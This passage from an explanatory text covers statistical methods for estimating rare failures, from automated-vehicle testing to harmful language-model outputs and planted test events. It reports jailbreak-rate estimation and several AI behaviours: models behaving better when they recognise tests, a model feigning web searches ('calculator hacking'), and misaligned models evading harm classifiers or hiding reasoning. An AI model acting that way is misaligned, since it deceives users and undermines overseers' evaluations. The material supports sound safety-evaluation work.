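For the pedestrian, the score could be the smallest gap between the car and a person. The tester runs 1,000 simulations and keeps the 100 with the smallest gaps. If the largest gap among those 100 is eight metres, that becomes the first threshold. The tester then makes small random changes to those 100 runs, rejects any change that widens the gap beyond eight metres, and continues until there are 1,000 runs again. The largest gap among the closest 100 might now be three metres, which becomes the next threshold. If the tester makes five such selections, and a tenth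 of the final 1,000 runs end in a collision, the estimate is 0.1⁵ × 0.1, or one in a million.

With N runs at each step, each factor of 0.1 has a relative variance of 0.9/(0.1 × N), or 9/N. The variances of the six factors add up to 54/N, so a 10% error would take 5,400 runs per step, or about 32,000 in total. The real number is higher, because this calculation assumes independent runs, and slightly altered copies of the same run are not independent. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with a probability of one in 100,000, for which splitting needs about 100,000 runs and plain sampling needs ten million.

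Splitting can also miss the white trailer, because the first selection discards runs with no pedestrian near the car. A score based on the car's distance to any object would fix this. But no score helps with a failure that has no near misses leading up to it, such as software that works perfectly until it processes one particular image.

Badly chosen thresholds can also make the estimate too high. Wang and colleagues tested a standard version of splitting on a program that reads handwritten digits, estimating how often small random changes to an image alter the program's answer. Plain sampling, with a million changes per image, gave an average of 0.40%. Standard splitting gave 0.96%, which they attribute to thresholds that were too loose. Their own method, SCARCE, replaces the hand-designed score with one learned from examples of failures, and it also gave 0.40%. They could check these estimates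 so precisely only because the failures were fairly common.

### Accelerated testing of automated vehicles

Traffic is harder to simulate efficiently than a single pedestrian, because many drivers make many decisions. The weight of a run is the product of the ratios f/g for every decision the tester altered. Suppose the tester alters 100 decisions, and each multiplies the weight by 0.5 or 1.5 with equal chance. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is 1.25¹⁰⁰, or nearly five billion. A handful of enormous weights then determine the estimate, and most tests contain none of them. If the tester alters only three decisions, the average squared weight is about 2, which is small enough to cause no trouble. Liu and Feng report that this effect can make importance sampling severely inefficient in complex scenarios, and that many methods therefore handle only short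 scenes with few moving objects.

In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) deal with this by altering the simulated traffic as little as possible. The cars around the vehicle under test drive normally most of the time and make a dangerous move, such as cutting in sharply, only at selected moments. A neural network chooses these moves. It is trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and receives rewards for good results. Since most moments in traffic are uneventful, Feng and colleagues removed them from the training data and joined up the safety-critical ones. Michigan Engineering (2023) explains that test vehicles then meet more rare events in less time, which makes testing much cheaper.

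The method reportedly produces unbiased estimates of crashes and near misses 1,000 to 100,000 times faster than simulating ordinary traffic. At that rate, Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles would shrink to between 2,750 and 275,000. The researchers also tested a real automated vehicle on highway and urban test tracks, using augmented reality to simulate the surrounding traffic.

Comparing the results with plain simulation is a good check on the weights, but not on the traffic model, because both methods use the same model. If real drivers do something that no simulated driver does, the fast and slow estimates will agree and both will be wrong. Testing a real vehicle on a track removes some of this uncertainty, since its sensors and brakes are real, but the other drivers are still simulated.

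### Estimating rare outputs of language models

A language model chooses its words partly at random, so it may refuse a dangerous request thousands of times and then answer it. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful questions to five openly available models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*. Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6% of the questions harmfully when it gave only its most likely answer, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when it answered each question 10,000 times.

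To estimate such probabilities with fewer answers, Angell and colleagues built an unsafe copy of each model. They averaged the model's internal activity over harmful and harmless examples, took the difference, and added it to the activity while the model wrote. The copy produces harmful answers far more often, and each one gets this weight:

weight = probability that the original model writes this answer / probability that the unsafe copy writes it

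The weight is again a product, here with one factor per word, so it would vary wildly for long answers. They limited this partly by having the unsafe copy write only the opening and the original model write the rest. They also blended the two models so that the copy could produce every answer the original could. Otherwise, the estimate could leave out some harmful answers.

With 500 answers, the method could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. At that probability, plain sampling would find no harmful answer in 500 tries about 95% of the time. Overall, the method matched plain sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The estimates were checked against 10,000 plainly sampled answers per question, so the check is weakest for the rarest outputs. A harmful answer with a probability of one in 10,000 would appear once on average in that sample, and a count of one is compatible with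 a true probability anywhere from about one in 400,000 to one in 1,800.

Rewording a question could greatly change the estimated chance of a harmful answer. For Phi-4, one of the five models, the estimate was about one in a million for a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, but 19% for a rewording with the same meaning. A precise estimate for one question is therefore little help in predicting the risk from another. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the tests covered only single questions to models that don't reason before answering.

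#### Extrapolating from small tests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, instead try to forecast the highest probability of an unwanted output among many untested questions. They estimate this probability, p, for each question in a small test, then look at how the highest values of p grow with the number of questions. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima, suggests that each tenfold increase in questions should divide −ln(p) for the question with the highest p by roughly the same number.

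For example, suppose the worst of 100 questions has a p of one in a million, and the worst of 1,000 has a p of one in 10,000. Then −ln(p) has fallen from 13.8 to 9.2, a factor of 1.5. Dividing by 1.5 for each further tenfold increase in questions gives 6.1 for 10,000 questions (a p of about 0.2%) and 4.1 for 100,000 (about 1.7%). In practice, Jones and colleagues fit a line to the ten highest values in the test.

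The forecasting method was tested on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, mostly using the probability of one specific harmful sentence as a stand-in for harmful instructions in general. Forecasts based on 100 to 1,000 questions predicted the worst case among up to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the actual worst case 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was about a factor of 50, so some forecasts were much further off.

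These tests extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, while companies' models answer billions of questions. The test questions and the later ones also came from the same source. If one question in 50,000 is of a completely different and more dangerous kind, a test of 1,000 will probably contain none, in which case the ten highest values can't show that such questions exist. The method would be more convincing if it had predicted failures in real use, where people change their questions after seeing what works.

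#### Splitting with learned scores

Wang and colleagues also applied SCARCE to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to break its safety rules. They scored each exchange by the internal activity of Llama Guard, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. Because a high score is only a stand-in for a real jailbreak, they corrected the result with labelled examples:

P(jailbreak) = P(high score) × precision / recall

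If two exchanges in 10,000 score high, precision is 60% and recall is 80%, the estimate is 1.5 jailbreaks in 10,000.

The average error was 2.6%, but the reference values were themselves uncertain by about ±28%, so the close agreement is partly luck. The rarity was also somewhat artificial, because automated attacks succeeded between 5% and 25% of the time and the researchers multiplied that rate by an assumed share of attackers among users, as low as one in 1,000. They assumed that other users added practically nothing to the overall rate. On that assumption, a tester could estimate the overall rate by running at most about 1,900 attacks, measuring the success rate to within 10%, and multiplying it by the share of attackers.

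For a new style of attack, the error was about 42% when the precision and recall were carried over from the old attacks. Measuring them again on the new attacks reduced the error to 2.9%. A tester therefore needs labelled examples of each kind of attack, and none exist for a kind that nobody has seen.

SCARCE also has a mathematical guarantee, but it limits only overestimates. If the estimate at each step is not too high on average, then with 95% confidence the overall estimate is no more than 20 times too high. An equally large underestimate would be more worrying for safety.

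#### Splitting without access to the model

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents RARETRAP, a form of splitting that needs only a model's replies. It uses a small second model to turn random numbers into prompts of 40 tokens (words or pieces of words). One failure it tests for is an extremely long reply, which wastes computing power. For this failure, the score is the length of the reply, so every step favours prompts that produce longer replies.

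For Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to a high level of reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a third of the replies in the final set reached the target of 20,000, so the estimate was:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

This took 3,700 queries. Treating the runs as independent gives an error of about 17% at best. Plain sampling would need roughly 100,000 queries to match that. Eshra and colleagues compared four settings with plain sampling on open models, and the average estimates all fell inside plain sampling's 95% intervals. They make no claim about accuracy for much rarer failures.

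Splitting works unusually well for reply length because a reply must pass 8,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000, whereas harmful advice may have no such intermediate stage. The results depend heavily on which small model generates the prompts. For Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2, the probability of an overlong reply was 55% with one prompt generator and 0.9% with another. Eshra and colleagues say the figures are suited to comparing models on the same prompts and are not estimates of how often these failures occur in real use.

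### OpenAI's deployment simulation

OpenAI tests unreleased models on past ChatGPT conversations (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*). The researchers remove identifying information, cut each conversation off after a user's message, and have the unreleased model write the next reply. Another model grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the release, the researchers grade real conversations the same way to measure how accurate the test's predictions were.

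According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and the largest errors were roughly ten times that. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

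A bigger sample would not have prevented that error. The researchers traced most of it to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, and calculated that a perfect copy of the real environment would have reduced their largest error to about 2.5-fold. Simulation with past conversations was also no better overall than assuming no change from the previous model, and was closer for only 11 of the 20 behaviours. It was closer for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rate changed by at least half, which are the changes a developer most needs to know about.

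The method's simulated conversations are also harder to recognise as tests. This is useful because models sometimes recognise a test and may then behave better than they otherwise would. GPT-5.2 classified about 5% of both real and simulated conversations as tests, compared with at least 98.9% of conversations in traditional evaluations.

OpenAI says the simulation can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than one message in 200,000, which is about half the prevalence of the invented detector's events. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. Williams and colleagues suggest importance sampling, which means sampling more heavily from conversations likely to cause trouble and correcting for it afterwards. They add that this would still miss failures caused by new abilities that old conversations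 don't involve. OpenAI therefore uses the simulation to supplement targeted tests and red-teaming, in which people or programs deliberately try to make a model misbehave.

Searching directly for failures can find ones that sampling would never reach, but it doesn't show how common they are. Jones and colleagues note that such a search can find failures too rare to matter and can miss common ones by looking in the wrong place.

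### Mistakes by the classifier that counts failures

All of these studies require judging whether each output is harmful, except RARETRAP's, which can simply measure a reply. A program usually does the judging because nobody could read a million outputs. That program is itself a rare-event detector, and its mistakes directly affect the estimate.

Suppose one output in a million is harmful, and a classifier catches every harmful output but also flags one harmless output in 10,000. In a million outputs, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and one harmful one. The estimated rate would then be about 101 in a million, roughly a hundred times too high, and a larger sample would make this estimate more precise without correcting the error.

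Importance sampling and splitting don't remove this error, because they estimate how often the classifier will label an output harmful. Splitting can make the error harder to notice. It keeps the highest-scoring outputs at each step, and if the scores come from the same classifier, some of those outputs will be harmless ones that the classifier scored too high.

A tester could in principle subtract the known false-positive rate. But to measure a true rate of one in a million to within 10%, they would have to know the false-positive rate of one in 10,000 to within 0.1%. By the same square-root rule, that takes a million false positives, which requires ten billion outputs known to be harmless.

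Having people check the outputs that the classifier flags takes much less work. With plain sampling, 100 million outputs would give them about 10,100 to check, of which 100 would be harmful. This would take about 840 hours at five minutes per output. Importance sampling can reduce the number of checks, as long as the confirmed outputs keep their weights.

If a classifier has 80% recall and its misses are spread evenly across kinds of harm, the estimated rate is a fifth too low, which hardly matters when the estimate is uncertain by a factor of two. Missing one kind of harm entirely matters more. Angell and colleagues warn that a sufficiently capable misaligned model could produce harmful behaviour that escapes the classifier. Williams and colleagues note that their graders often rely on a model's written reasoning to detect deception, and that future models' reasoning may be less open or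 harder to follow.

### Planting events in a live system

A simulator tests only the parts of a system that its builders included. To test the whole working system, an operator can insert an artificial event into its live input and see whether anyone responds. Airports do this with projected images of guns, and Evans and colleagues did it with mammograms.

A bank could plant a fraud in five steps:

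1. A tester builds a false payment from a test account, with a realistic history of purchases.
2. Software records the payment's identity in a log that fraud staff can't see, and sends it through the normal system.
3. The detector scores it, and any alarm joins the ordinary queue.
4. When an analyst makes a decision, the software reveals the test and cancels any further action, so that no money moves and nobody calls the police.
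5. The tester records whether the payment raised an alarm, whether the analyst accepted it, and how long each step took.

Planting events measures recall for the whole chain, including filters, queues and tired reviewers, and shows where each missed event was lost. If 300 planted payments lead to 270 alarms, of which analysts accept 189 and act on 170 in time, timely recall is 57%. The largest loss is the 81 true alarms that analysts don't accept, so improving review would help more than improving the detector.

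#### How many to plant

Planting too many events changes the behaviour being measured, because reviewers miss fewer targets when targets are common. If the operator of the invented detector planted ten events a day, about 9% of alarms would be true instead of 0.9%. Going by the experiments of Wolfe's group, reviewers might then miss about 16% of true alarms instead of 30%. Measured recall for the whole system would be 76%, while recall on ordinary days would still be 63%.

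Planting one event a day raises the share of real alarms only to about 1.8%, but at that rate it takes ten months to collect 300 results. The operator can save time by testing the software separately. A thousand planted cases add only 1% to a day's traffic, and if the software removes their alarms before they reach the queue, staff never see them. If the detector flags about 900 of the cases, the operator knows its recall on events of that kind to within about two percentage points. The operator then needs the slower test only for the reviewers and the steps that follow.

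Operators also have to keep planted events out of their ordinary records. A fraud total that includes test payments is wrong, and a detector trained on those payments may learn to recognise the testers' habits.

#### Events unlike the planted ones

Recall on planted events applies to real events only if the two are alike. The easiest way to make realistic events is to copy those that the detector has already caught, and this is also the easiest way to get a misleading result. Take the version of the invented detector that catches 99% of common events and 9% of unusual ones. Of the events it has caught, 99% are common. If testers plant events in that proportion, expected recall is:

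0.99 × 0.99 + 0.01 × 0.09 = 0.98

The true figure is 90%. Planting a thousand such events instead of a hundred would only narrow the interval around 98%.

Planted events can also be too easy in ways that their makers don't notice. An inserted image may have slightly sharper edges than the rest of the scan, or all the test payments may come from accounts opened in the same week. Both the detector and the reviewers may learn to recognize these signs. Planted events can be too hard if testers who know the detector well design them to get past it. Such events are useful for finding weaknesses, but the detector's recall on them is not an estimate of its recall on ordinary events.

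Where a tester inserts an event also determines which parts of the system are tested. A projected image of a gun tests the airport screener but not the X-ray machine, since the image never passes through it. At a school like Antioch High, adding pictures of guns to the video would test the software but not the camera coverage. To test coverage, someone would have to carry a replica through the empty building, with the police informed beforehand. A drill could also include an alert that staff cancel, to check whether everyone who received the alert notices the cancellation, the step that failed at Kenwood High School.

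### Simulated, planted and natural events

| | Simulated events | Planted events | Natural events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realism | Depends on the simulator | Real system and staff, artificial event | Complete |
| Main cost | Building and checking the simulator | Staff time and the risk of a mistaken response | Waiting, and searching for misses |
| Number available | Thousands to millions | Few if people review them, many if only software does | As many as occur |
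| Coverage | Kinds that the simulator can produce | Kinds that testers think of and can safely stage | Every kind, but new or very rare ones may not have occurred yet |
| Misses | All known | All known | Often unknown |

Simulation is the only practical choice for events that nobody can safely stage, such as a fatal crash, and for testing a new version of a detector before release. Planting is better for testing whether staff respond. Neither method measures how often real events occur, so estimating precision and the expected number of misses still requires a prevalence estimate from another source.

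An operator can use real events, though few, to check whether the planted ones are realistic. In 100 days the invented detector catches about 90 real events, and the operator can compare their scores with those of the planted events it caught. If the planted events score much higher, they are too easy to detect. Similar scores are weaker evidence that the planted events are realistic, because the comparison leaves out the real events that the detector missed.

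A real miss discovered through a customer's complaint or a later diagnosis is therefore especially valuable to testers. It may be the only example of its kind, which is too few to measure recall, but testers can model new test events on it. If a thief gets past a bank's detector by splitting one large theft into 40 small payments, testers can vary the amounts, timing and accounts, and run hundreds of versions through the detector the same week.
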